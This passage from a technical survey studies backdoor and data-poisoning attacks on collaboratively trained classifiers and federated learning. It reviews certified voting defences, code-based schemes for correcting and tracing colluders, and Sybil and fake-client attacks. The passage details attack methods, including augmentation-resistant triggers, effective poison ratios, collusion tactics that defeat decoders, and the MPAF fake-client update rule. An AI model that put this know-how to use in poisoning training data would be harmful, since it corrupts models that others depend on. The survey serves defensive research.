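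The failed attacks in their tests help explain why contributor-aware training did well. Small patches on images from the target class succeeded only 10.1% of the time with FixMatch, because its heavy alterations to the images often crop or cover the patch. Fixed triggers on images from other classes failed completely. A model will usually predict "stop" for an unlabelled stop sign with a sticker, and training on that prediction teaches it to ignore the sticker. Dawson and colleagues used small patches on images from every class, so their attack had both weaknesses.

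A sturdier trigger can overcome the first of them. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, put a pattern in all four corners of the image so that it survives flipping and usually cropping. They also altered the images in ways that changed the labels the model was likely to guess. Their attacks on FixMatch had average success rates of up to 96.9%.

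Neither study tested contributor-aware training, and both gave the model far fewer labels than Dawson and colleagues did. The CIFAR-10 experiments with FixMatch used 100 or 250 labelled images, whereas an honest contributor in the five-way split had between 11,250 and 17,500. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of labels and still had success rates above 70%, but they did not test at the larger scale. If the attack carries over, a single contributor could plant a backdoor in all five models, and dropping that contributor's model from the vote would leave that contributor's images in the other models' training data.

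Colluders could also pool their unlabelled images, with five contributors each supplying 20 of the 100 gridded images. They would need to agree on the total, because the grid attack worked best when poison made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of the training data. Above that range, the model gave some of the poisoned images other labels, so the trigger was no longer consistently linked to one label.

### How large a lead the vote needs

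If each model trains only on its own share of the data, one contributor's images can no longer affect another's model. It also becomes possible to prove how many bad models a vote can withstand. Let n_A be the number of votes for the winning label and n_B the number for its closest rival. The winner stays the same after any change to at most

r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋

models, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The division by two is there because a model that switches sides takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the rival.

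A 5 to 0 vote therefore withstands two bad models, 4 to 1 withstands one, and 3 to 2 withstands none. The defender sees only the votes of models that may already be poisoned, but the formula still applies: if no more than r of the models are bad, replacing them with clean ones would give the same answer. If the colluders won 3 to 2, the result would have no guarantee, so the defender would at least know that it might be poisoned. If four of the five models were bad, they would win 4 to 1, and the guarantee would not apply because it covers only one bad model.

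*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such guarantees also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. A sticker large enough to hide the word "stop" would break that condition. The defender can also give every model the same extra data known to be clean without weakening the guarantee, as in the general version set out in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026).

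Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply the formula to data with no record of contributors. They assign each training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the example, such as the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by k. They then train one model per group and have the models vote. Adding or deleting one example changes one group, so r becomes a number of added or deleted examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to a different group.

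The table shows the number of changes that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Provably harmless changes | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% |
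| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% |

More models mean more votes, but each model has less data and makes more mistakes, which shrinks the winning label's lead. Handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from 20 images, but for harder tasks the guarantee covers only a handful of poisoned examples. There may not be much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples to learn, no method can withstand much more than N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N. Splitting the data into groups of about n comes within a constant factor of this conjectured limit.

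Levine and Feizi also tried letting every model use the whole dataset without labels, as Dawson and colleagues do. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 90.9%, and the vote withstood 25 label changes. The proof requires the images themselves to be trustworthy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) has the same requirement, but it calculates the exact number of label changes a vote can withstand, where the formula gives only a lower bound. Neither guarantee covers a contributor who can put stickers on photographs.

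### Splitting by example or by contributor

How the data is split determines how many models each colluder can affect. Suppose the road-sign collector either divides the 10,000 photographs into 50 groups by pixel values or keeps the ten contributions separate, and doesn't share unlabelled images in either case.

| Attacker | Models within reach, split by example | Models within reach, split by contributor |
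|---|---|---|
| One colluder with 100 poisoned photographs | Up to 50 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| Three colluders with 100 each | Up to 50 of 50 | 3 of 10 |
| One person with 300 under a single name | Up to 50 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
| One person with 300 under three names | Up to 50 of 50 | 3 of 10 |

Splitting by example puts about six of the colluders' 300 photographs in each group of 200. Experiments would have to show whether six are enough to create a backdoor. A guarantee against 300 added photographs would need a lead of at least 600 votes, and so at least 600 models with about 17 photographs each. Attackers who know the rule for assigning photographs can also change a few pixels to choose which groups receive their poison, and they might concentrate it in 26 of the 50, which is a majority. The guarantee covers this case, but the figure of six per group assumes that the poison is spread evenly.

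Splitting by contributor gives a much stronger guarantee in this example, since a lead of seven votes out of ten is always enough against three colluders. The last row of the table shows its weakness: an attacker who can easily create identities gets more votes. Splitting by example does not use contributors' names, so opening more accounts does not help the attacker unless it allows more poisoned photographs.

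Voting among separate models also requires each contributor's data to cover the whole task. Dawson and colleagues divided their data at random, so every honest contributor had examples of every class. If each supplier of plant photographs covers a single species, as in the example from *Wicked Oddities*, each honest model will be trained on only one species and the vote will be useless.

Small contributors can be combined into groups. In federated learning, *FLCert* (2022) divides the clients into separate groups, trains one global model per group and takes a majority vote. Larger groups produce better models, but one malicious client may be enough to corrupt its group's model. If the ten road-sign fleets were paired at random, there would be a two-in-three chance that the three colluders were all in different pairs. They could then control three of the five votes, whereas with one model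 per fleet they would have lost 7 to 3. Other schemes let training sets overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this with individual examples to get stronger guarantees.

### A fixed share of bad sources

Voting is only one way to use a record of which contributor supplied which data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) studied what any learning method could achieve with N sources of m examples each when an adversary controls a share α of the sources. The adversary sees all the data, knows the learning method and can fully coordinate the sources it controls. The honest sources all draw from the same distribution.

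If the collector merges the data and forgets the sources, more data may never remove the error caused by bad sources. Let α be the fraction of sources that are bad and m the amount of data. For any merging method, there is a case where the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) in more than one run out of twenty, however large m is. With three bad sources out of ten, this threshold is 5.4%. If the collector keeps the sources apart and fewer than half are bad, the error can approach the best possible as m grows.

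The method behind this result compares every pair of sources. The distance between two sources is the largest difference in error rate that any one candidate model would have between them. The collector trusts a source if it is close to at least half of the others, then trains on the trusted sources together. With an honest majority, every trusted source must be close to at least one honest source, so it can't do much harm. If three of five sources colluded, the collector would trust them and reject the two honest ones, because each colluder would be close to two of the other four sources and each honest source would be close to only one.

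With g honest sources, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(gm) + α/√m.

The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the extra error caused by the bad sources. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that some extra error is unavoidable. If the share of bad sources stays the same, adding sources cannot bring the error to zero unless each source also supplies more examples.

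This theory offers less protection against backdoors than against other poisoning, because it measures average error on ordinary data. If one ordinary photograph in a thousand has a yellow sticker, a perfect backdoor raises a model's average error by only 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expression above falls below 0.1% for the road-sign case only when each contributor supplies about 460,000 photographs. Comparing sources is also impractical for large neural networks, because such a network can fit one contributor's photographs perfectly and get another's all wrong, so even two honest sources would look far apart. The vote-margin guarantee has neither problem, since it applies to each image separately, including triggered ones.

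Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, reached a similar conclusion about a simpler task, estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean by a certain misspelling, and they expect groups to try to influence such suggestions together. Each phone supplies k observations, a share ε of the phones are malicious, and honest phones may differ from the true distribution by up to η. No method can reliably achieve an error below

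2η + ε/√(2k),

where the error is the sum of the differences between estimated and true probabilities. This holds even with an unlimited number of phones. If 30% are malicious, honest users are identical and each phone supplies 100 observations, the limit is about 0.021, so the colluders can shift roughly one percentage point of probability to the word they want. With 10,000 observations per phone, they can shift only a tenth as much, because a small batch can look odd by chance but a large one can't. At ε = 1/2 nothing useful is possible, since the two halves of the data are equally believable.

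For ε below 1/900, Qiao and Valiant also give a method that comes within a constant factor of the limit. The η term does not shrink with more observations, so colluders can hide a larger shift when honest contributors differ more from one another.

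## Training on overlapping sets of contributors to correct and trace an attack

When each contributor's data trains a separate model and the models vote, each model learns from very little data. In the road-sign case, each of ten models would learn from a tenth of the photographs. *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, by Qiao, Bai and colleagues, instead trains each model on several contributors' data and can use the same contributor's data in more than one model. A decoder replaces the majority vote and compares the models' answers with the list of whose data trained which model. It can sometimes recover the right label when most of the models give the wrong one.

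That list is a matrix H of zeros and ones, which the researchers call a code. It has a row for each model and a column for each contributor, with H_ij = 1 if model i trains on contributor j's data. The smallest number of ones in any row is r. If all n contributors supply equal amounts of data, every model trains on at least r/n of it.

If up to k contributors collude, their columns can be merged into one that has a 1 wherever any of them has a 1. The merged column marks every model that trains on at least one colluder. The paper defines three kinds of code by the properties of these merged columns.

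- A detection code reveals that an attack is under way. No merged column may consist entirely of ones, because every model would then give the attacker's answer and nothing would look wrong.
- A correction code also recovers the right label. No two merged columns may be exact opposites, or the same split among the models would have two explanations with opposite right answers.
- A tracking code also identifies the colluders, so every set of up to k contributors must have a different merged column.

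The codes work reliably only under two assumptions, independence and determinism. Independence means a contributor who can backdoor a model trained on everyone's data can also backdoor a model trained on any subset that includes their own data. Determinism means all the backdoored models give a triggered image the same wrong label. If the clean models are also accurate, the image receives only two labels, the right one and the target.

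### Which attackers count towards k

The number k is the size of the largest group of attackers that share a trigger, and it can be much smaller than the total number of attackers. In the road-sign case k is 3, and it would still be 3 if each of the other seven contributors planted a private trigger, because a photograph with the yellow sticker activates only the backdoor that the three colluders planted. A code built for k = 1 works even if every contributor is an attacker, as long as no two use the same trigger. If two share a trigger, the defender needs a code for k = 2.

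This rule assumes that each test image activates only one group's backdoor. However, colluders with different triggers can put all of them on the same image, and *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* found that similar triggers can activate each other's backdoors. A safer value for k is therefore the number of contributors whose backdoors a single image can activate.

### Two codes for six contributors

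Qiao and colleagues give two correction codes for six contributors and three models, both designed to handle one attacker. In the first, each contributor's data go to only one model.

| Separate groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second, each contributor's data go to two models, so each model trains on four contributors instead of two.

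| Overlapping groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If contributor 1 attacks alone under the second code, models A and B output "speed limit" and model C outputs "stop". A majority vote would return the wrong label, but the decoder returns "stop". A single attacker always corrupts exactly two of these models, so the model that disagrees with the other two must be correct. The next table follows from the matrices under the two assumptions.

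| Attackers | Separate groups | Overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is wrong; decoder returns "stop" | A and B are wrong; decoder returns "stop" |
| 1 and 2 | A is wrong; decoder returns "stop" | A and B are wrong; decoder returns "stop" |
| 1 and 3 | A and B are wrong; decoder returns "speed limit" and blames 5 or 6 | All are wrong; decoder returns "speed limit" and sees no attack |

Contributors 1 and 2 have identical columns, so the second adds nothing to the first's attack. Contributors 1 and 3 together defeat both codes. With separate groups, the only single-attacker explanation is that someone in the third group corrupted model C, so the decoder accuses that group's two honest members. With overlapping groups, the three models agree, so the attack goes undetected. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 would defeat either code in this way.

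Colluders can also break the independence assumption by each supplying less poison. Suppose contributors 1 and 3 each supply too few stickered photographs to backdoor a model alone, but enough together. Under the overlapping code, only model A trains on both contributors' data, so A outputs "speed limit" while B and C output "stop". The decoder is designed for an attacker who corrupts two models, so it treats B and C as wrong, returns "speed limit" and identifies the attacker as contributor 5 or 6, whose data went to both B and C. A simple majority vote would have returned "stop". Qiao and colleagues did not test this attack, but the threshold results for language models suggest that colluders could arrange it if they knew roughly how much poison a backdoor needs.

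### What it costs to use more of the data

With separate groups, a majority vote needs at least 2k + 1 models to withstand k attackers, so each model can use at most 1/(2k + 1) of the data. That is a third for one attacker, a fifth for two and a seventh for three. Overlapping groups can slightly exceed this limit, although Qiao and colleagues present it as applying to majority voting in general. If five contributors are arranged in a circle and each pair of neighbours trains one model, every model uses 40% of the data and a single attacker can affect only two of the five models.

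A decoder can do much better, because in principle it needs only one clean model. For every set of k colluders, some model must leave all of them out. This requires at least n = k + r contributors. With exactly that many, each model trains on r contributors and omits the other k, so it is clean for exactly one set of k colluders. The code therefore needs one model for each such set, or C(k + r, k) models, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Qiao and colleagues prove that this many models are also enough to correct the label when r is greater than 1.

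| Colluders k | Contributors k + r | Share of data per model | Models needed | Share with separate groups and a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 28 | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 20 | 14% |
| 3 | 10 | 70% | 120 | 14% |
| 6 | 20 | 70% | 38,760 | 8% |

When r is 1, each contributor has a separate model, and correction requires one additional model trained on all contributors' data. That data always includes the colluders' data, so if the models disagree, the additional model's label is the one to reject.

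The fifth row of the table is the road-sign case. The collector would train 120 models, each leaving out a different set of three contributors, and the three colluders would corrupt 119 of them. The collector could instead group the ten contributors into five pairs and train only ten models, each on a different two pairs. The three colluders belong to at most three pairs, so at least two pairs are clean, and so is the model trained on them. Each model uses 40% of the data.

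Pairing works because copying columns adds contributors without adding models. For a fixed k and a fixed share of the data, the number of models doesn't depend on the number of contributors. But if the number of colluders grows in proportion to the number of contributors, the number of models grows exponentially. At the proportions of the road-sign case, nine colluders among 30 contributors would require more than 14 million models.

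### Decoding when clean models make mistakes

If a decoder can accept one model's answer over that of 119 others, a single model's mistake can make it wrong. Suppose one of 120 clean models misread a plain stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The votes would be the same as if three colluders had attacked a photograph of a speed-limit sign.

Qiao and colleagues deal with this by calculating probabilities. They first run each model on clean images to estimate C_i(l, y), the probability that model i gives label y to an image whose true label is l. The decoder then considers every combination of a set of suspects x, a target t and a true label l, and scores it by

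Q(|x|)/C(n, |x|) × Π P_i,

where Q(|x|) is the assumed probability of that number of attackers and the product runs over all the models. If model i trains on none of the suspects, P_i is C_i(l, y_i), where y_i is the label the model actually gave. If it trains on a suspect, P_i is

S × [y_i = t] + (1 − S) × C_i(l, y_i),

where S is the assumed success rate of the attack and the square bracket is 1 if the label is the target and 0 otherwise. The decoder chooses the label whose explanations have the highest total probability, including the explanation that nobody attacked. It chooses the suspects in a similar way.

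The calculation takes time proportional to n^k × m × c² for m models and c classes. There are 696 possible sets of one to three suspects among 16 contributors, and about 79 million sets of one to five among 100.

Mistakes by clean models also reduce the number of colluders a code can handle. One code in the paper has six models and eight contributors and is built for k = 2. Two colluders can produce a five-to-one vote, but so can a single clean model's mistake, and the decoder can't distinguish the two cases. A lone attacker produces a three-to-three vote. Three clean models seldom make the same mistake, so the code is reliable against one attacker but not against two.

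The experiments show the same loss. The researchers divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among twelve contributors, up to three of whom were attackers. Each attacker added a random 3×3-pixel trigger to 5% of their own data. One code, built for k = 4, trained each model on data from a third of the contributors and needs 15 models by the paper's construction. The other, built for k = 2, trained each model on data from half of the contributors and needs six models. The first code was effective against one, two and three attackers, while the second was reliable only against one. The paper doesn't say outright that the attackers in each test shared a trigger, but they probably did, since a code for k = 1 would otherwise have been enough.

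Separate groups had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images, particularly when the contributors had very different mixtures of classes. Random overlapping groups did better with the decoder than with a majority vote, but they did worse than the designed codes, especially when each model used half of the data. The decoder also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary images because it treated some of the models' errors as attacks. This was more likely because it was set up as if half of all test images were under attack. Operators of a real service would expect far fewer attacks and could set the decoder to flag them less readily.

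### Naming several colluders at once

Qiao and colleagues track colluders using ideas from group testing, a method for finding a few infected people without testing everyone separately. In the standard model, which *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (2026) also uses, a laboratory pools samples from several people, and the pool tests positive if at least one of them is infected. Each person's sample goes into several pools, and the pattern of positive pools shows who is infected. In a tracking code, the models are the pools, the colluders are the infected people, and the attacker's label is the positive result.

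A small example, which is not from the paper, shows how this can identify two colluders. Twelve contributors are assigned to nine models so that each contributor's data go to three models, each model trains on data from four contributors, and no two contributors share more than one model. The suspects are the contributors whose three models all gave the attacker's label, which includes both colluders. An honest contributor shares at most one model with each colluder, so at least one of the honest contributor's models is clean. With three colluders the method can fail, because an honest contributor may share a different model with each of them and become a suspect too.

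In group testing, the tester knows which result is positive, but the defender here sees two labels and has to work out which one is the attacker's. In the example, two colluders can corrupt six models and leave three clean, but a single colluder who corrupted only those three would produce the same split. Training a tenth model on all twelve contributors resolves the ambiguity, because its label is always the attacker's. Qiao and colleagues generalize this by stacking a correction code on top of a group-testing matrix. One of their codes uses eleven models to identify up to two colluders among eight contributors. Typical group-testing matrices need a number of pools that grows as k² log n for k colluders among n contributors, so the number of models rises much faster with colluders than with contributors.

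With such a code, a single triggered image is enough to identify all the colluders without retraining, whereas removing contributors one at a time can miss them all. The tracking tests used 16 contributors and two codes, one built for a single attacker and one for two. The table gives the average number of attackers the decoder correctly identified, followed by the average number of honest contributors it wrongly flagged.

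| Dataset | Actual attackers | Code for one attacker | Code for two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.00 right, 0.00 wrong | 1.00 right, 0.01 wrong |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.29 right, 0.71 wrong | 1.99 right, 0.01 wrong |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.27 right, 0.73 wrong | 2.68 right, 0.31 wrong |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.97 right, 0.03 wrong | 0.83 right, 0.38 wrong |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.18 right, 0.82 wrong | 1.72 right, 0.26 wrong |
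| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.20 right, 0.80 wrong | 2.36 right, 0.36 wrong |

When there were two attackers but the code was designed for one, the decoder named about one person on average, usually an innocent one, as expected from the six-contributor example. With the code for two attackers, the decoder did well on MNIST but named an honest contributor in a substantial minority of the CIFAR-10 tests, even when there was only one attacker. The researchers tested tracking only with contributors whose data were alike. A defender planning to ban people on this evidence would want to repeat the test with several triggered images.

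### Group testing during federated training

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies group testing to clients during training. It assumes secure aggregation, a protocol that protects each client's privacy by showing the server only the sum of several clients' updates. In the main experiments, 15 clients belong to eight overlapping groups of four. The server tests each group's combined model on 100 clean examples, uses the eight results to work out which clients are probably malicious, and continues training without them.

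The malicious clients could collude, and in one experiment on CIFAR-10 they all relabelled their pictures of horses as deer. The table shows the share of horses that the finished model classified as deer.

| Malicious clients | No defence | FedGT | Server told who is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

With five malicious clients, FedGT had an overall accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 80.5% for the server that knew whom to exclude, because FedGT also removed honest clients. A second version removed only as many clients as it estimated to be malicious. Its accuracy was 79.5%, but the model labelled 18.6% of horses as deer. The first version lost more accuracy on skin-lesion photographs from different imaging systems. With five malicious clients, its average accuracy per class was 54.9%, compared with 61.0% for the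 server that knew whom to exclude.

The method needs some groups with no malicious clients. If all eight groups test positive, it flags all 15 clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues limited the design to five malicious clients so that this would happen at most a fifth of the time, assuming malicious clients are placed in the groups at random.

An attack that relabels horses as deer is easier to catch than a backdoor, because the resulting model does badly on ordinary pictures of horses. A model with a sticker backdoor would probably pass the test on 100 clean examples. FedGT can use any test of a group's model, so a server that had already captured a triggered image could test with that instead. *SMTFL* (2025) has a similar limitation. It gives every client in a group the same score, based on how the group's combined update affects the global model's performance. It then regroups the clients in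 later rounds to separate the honest from the malicious. *SMTFL* acknowledges that shared scores can lead to false accusations.

### Federated guarantees that count every malicious client

Most later work on provable defences for federated learning keeps the majority vote. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train each model on a random set of s clients out of n, so the sets can overlap. If the winning label has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up has p₂, then m malicious clients cannot change the result as long as

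p₁ − p₂ > 2 − 2 × C(n − m, s)/C(n, s).

The fraction on the right is the share of sets that contain no malicious client. The share of the remaining sets counts twice, as in the formula for separate models, because each of their models can take a vote from the leading label and give it to another. If the ten road-sign fleets formed all 45 possible pairs, the three colluders would be in 24 of them, so even a unanimous vote would have no guarantee.

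A server with many clients cannot train every possible model, so Cao and colleagues train a random sample and estimate the vote shares from it. Their guarantee therefore has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong. With 500 models, each trained by ten of 1,000 clients, their method guaranteed 88% accuracy on MNIST against 20 malicious clients. By the formula, 18% of sets of ten contain at least one of the 20, so the winning label needs a lead of 37 percentage points. Sets of that size cannot guarantee any prediction against more than 66 malicious clients in 1,000.

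Separate groups tolerate more malicious clients than overlapping ones, because each client can affect only one model. With 1,000 clients split into 500 separate groups, *FLCert* guaranteed 81% accuracy on MNIST against 100 malicious clients. *FLCert* also criticises an earlier method, CRFL, because its guarantee applies only to one kind of backdoor attack and only if the malicious clients change their data by a limited amount. A single client using a different attack could break CRFL.

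The guarantees of Cao and colleagues and of *FLCert* don't require independence or determinism, because they assume that a malicious client can dictate the output of every model it helps train. But every malicious client counts toward m, whatever trigger it uses. If the seven other road-sign fleets each planted a private trigger, m would be ten and no guarantee would remain, although k would still be three.

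Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, extend the vote to agents that learn by trial and error. Separate groups of agents each train a policy, which chooses an action in each situation. When the actions come from a fixed list, the system takes the most popular one, and this choice provably stays the same if the number of malicious agents is below a threshold. When actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to push a cart, the system takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals. An attack can then move the result only a limited distance if there are fewer malicious agents than half the number of groups. Defences without a proof often assume a limit on the number of attackers too. For example, *FedSurrogate* (2026) allows malicious clients to coordinate but assumes that they make up less than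 half of all clients.

Random grouping works badly when clients have very different data, because some groups may have no examples of a class. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 clients who each had only two of the ten digits in MNIST. The server collects one update from each client, uses the updates to infer which clients have similar data, and then spreads similar clients across different groups. With 50 examples per client and 20 groups, this guaranteed more than 80% accuracy against up to five malicious clients, while *FLCert*'s random groups did so against up to two. Putting similar clients together guaranteed only 26.7% accuracy, even with no malicious clients.

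Nakada and colleagues also ran a real attack by colluders who shared a small trigger and the target label "0". Without any grouping, one to three malicious clients were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. With eight malicious clients, *CARVY-FL* reduced the attack's average success by about 50% on MNIST compared with random groups. The advantage sometimes disappeared with ten or eleven malicious clients, who could reach at least half of the 20 groups. For *CARVY-FL*, the test put each colluder in a different group, but under random assignment some shared a group, so ten colluders reached only 8.7 groups on average.

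Colluders might create such a spread deliberately. *FLCert* assigns clients to groups by user ID, which clients cannot change after registration. *CARVY-FL* assigns clients to groups based on their updates, and Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could alter its update to influence its group.

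## One attacker behind many identities

A defense guaranteed to work against up to three malicious contributors may fail if one person can register four times. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied this problem in peer-to-peer systems, where computers store data or do calculations for one another. Such systems often give the same task to several computers so that one dishonest computer cannot spoil the result, but this fails if several of the chosen identities belong to the same computer. Douceur proved that, without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant can always pass as several, except under conditions he considered unrealistic in a large system.

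The proof assumes that participants know one another only through messages. Its other assumptions favour the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can break standard cryptography. The only direct way for two identities to show that they are separate is then to complete a task that one participant could not complete alone. For example, the system might send each identity a different puzzle that takes a lot of computation and set a time limit for solving it. Douceur showed four ways around such tests.

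- A participant with 20 times the computing power of the weakest honest one can solve 20 puzzles in the time allowed, and so pass as 20 participants.
- If identities take the test at different times, one participant can pass as any number of them by using the same computer again for each test.
- If the system also accepts newcomers that q existing identities vouch for, q dishonest participants can vouch for any number of invented ones. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to pass as q.
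- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of q honest participants. With 100 honest participants and q = 10, that makes ten identities.

If each attacker can pass as g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share φ/g of bad participants. With φ = 30% and five identities per attacker, the limit is 6% of participants.

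Federated learning has a central server, but the server can vouch for clients' identities only if it can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. It could instead test all clients' computing resources at the same time, repeating the test whenever anyone joins, but an attacker with a rented data centre could still pose as a large number of phones.

### Why a fixed limit on attackers fails

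Many defences in federated learning replace the plain average of the clients' updates with a rule that gives less influence to unusual ones. For each parameter, the median takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean averages the values left after removing a fixed share of the highest and lowest. Multi-Krum works on whole updates. With n clients and an assumed maximum of f attackers, it adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, discards the f updates with the largest totals and averages the others.

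Suppose seven honest road-sign fleets each propose changing a parameter by 1, and an attacker wants to change it by 5. The table shows the result when the attacker has three accounts and when the attacker has eight.

| Rule | Three Sybils | Eight Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Median | 1 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% removed from each end | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 3 | 1 | 3.7 |

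With eight Sybils, Multi-Krum discards three honest fleets, because the Sybils now have more close neighbours than the honest fleets do. Setting f higher does not help. Multi-Krum derives from Krum, whose guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. With seven honest fleets, that guarantee covers at most four Sybils, whereas the median withstands six.

Guarantees based on voting have the same weakness. With its 500 groups, *FLCert* cannot guarantee any prediction against more than 250 malicious clients, even when the vote is unanimous. An attacker who can add fake clients can add enough to exceed such a limit, as Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*.

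### Tests with Sybils on handwritten digits

In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) tested the three rules on MNIST with a single-layer classifier. Ten honest clients each held the images of one digit, and the attacker added up to nine Sybils. In the label-flipping attack, every Sybil held the same images of the digit 1, labelled "7". In the backdoor attack, each Sybil held a random selection of digits, with a white pixel in the bottom-right corner as the trigger and "7" as the target label.

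Under plain averaging, the attacks became much more successful once the Sybils outnumbered the honest clients with the attacked class. Only one honest client held each digit, so two Sybils were enough. Multi-Krum did especially badly, even though the researchers set f to the true number of Sybils. It removed honest clients because those with different digits sent very different updates, while the Sybils' updates resembled one another. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of Sybils grew.

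These rules do worse when each client has only a single digit, because every honest client then looks unusual. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided real patient records among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all withstood a minority of Sybils, but failed when half of the participants were Sybils that had trained on real records with reversed labels.

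Fung and colleagues also describe training inflation, an attack that wastes resources. Federated training often stops when the updates become small or the error on test data stops falling. Five Sybils among ten honest clients could keep disturbing the model so that it never met the stopping condition. They could also avoid suspicion by gradually shrinking their updates and letting the training finish later. Multi-Krum prevented the attack when f was greater than the number of Sybils, but not when f was 2 and there were five Sybils.

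### Clones, act-alikes and clowns

Fung and colleagues classify Sybil strategies by the data behind the updates, the degree of coordination and the length of time each identity stays.

| Feature | Strategy | What the Sybils do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clones | Train on identical data |
| Data | Act-alikes | Train on different data |
| Data | Clowns | Send invented updates without training on any data |
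| Coordination | Uncoordinated | Work separately during training |
| Coordination | Swarm | Exchange information occasionally |
| Coordination | Puppets | Synchronise in every round |
| Time in the system | Remainers | Join and stay |
| Time in the system | Churners | Join, leave and sometimes return |

Coordination here means communication during training, which lets one Sybil's update depend on another's. Uncoordinated Sybils can still share a trigger and a target label, because the attacker can give them the same instructions before training starts. The difference between clones and act-alikes is less strict than it appears in the table. Fung and colleagues call all the Sybils in their poisoning tests clones, although those in the backdoor attack held different images.

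Remainers can build a good reputation before they attack, while churners can discard a bad one and make it harder for the server to connect an account's past and present behaviour. When Fung and colleagues wrote, neither attacks nor defences used churn, and researchers had not tried many of the other combinations either.

Adding accounts gives the attacker more influence but no more knowledge, because every client receives the same global model.

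### Fake clients without any data

Later work often calls these identities fake clients, to distinguish them from real devices that an attacker has taken over. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the two and describes fake clients as cheaper and easier to use, because the attacker does not have to get past the security software on anyone's device.

This difference in cost undermines an earlier argument that large federated systems were safe in practice because an attacker could afford to take over only a tiny share of devices, such as 0.01%. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) reply that free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on one computer.

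Their attack needs no training data and no knowledge of the server's defence. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters. In each round t, every fake client sends

λ(w′ − w_t),

where w_t is the current global model and λ is a large number. The update points from the current model towards the useless one. In the experiments, λ was a million and there were 1,000 genuine clients. Ten fake clients reduced a plainly averaged model to random guessing. On a dataset of shopping records, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%.

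The trimmed mean failed even though the fakes were far from a majority and the server knew exactly how many there were. This is probably because the fakes all push a given parameter in the same direction. The server removes their values from one end of the range but must remove an equal number of honest values from the other, so the average of the rest is still skewed in the attacker's direction. Limiting the size of each update did not stop the attack either. On a dataset of clothing images, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack.

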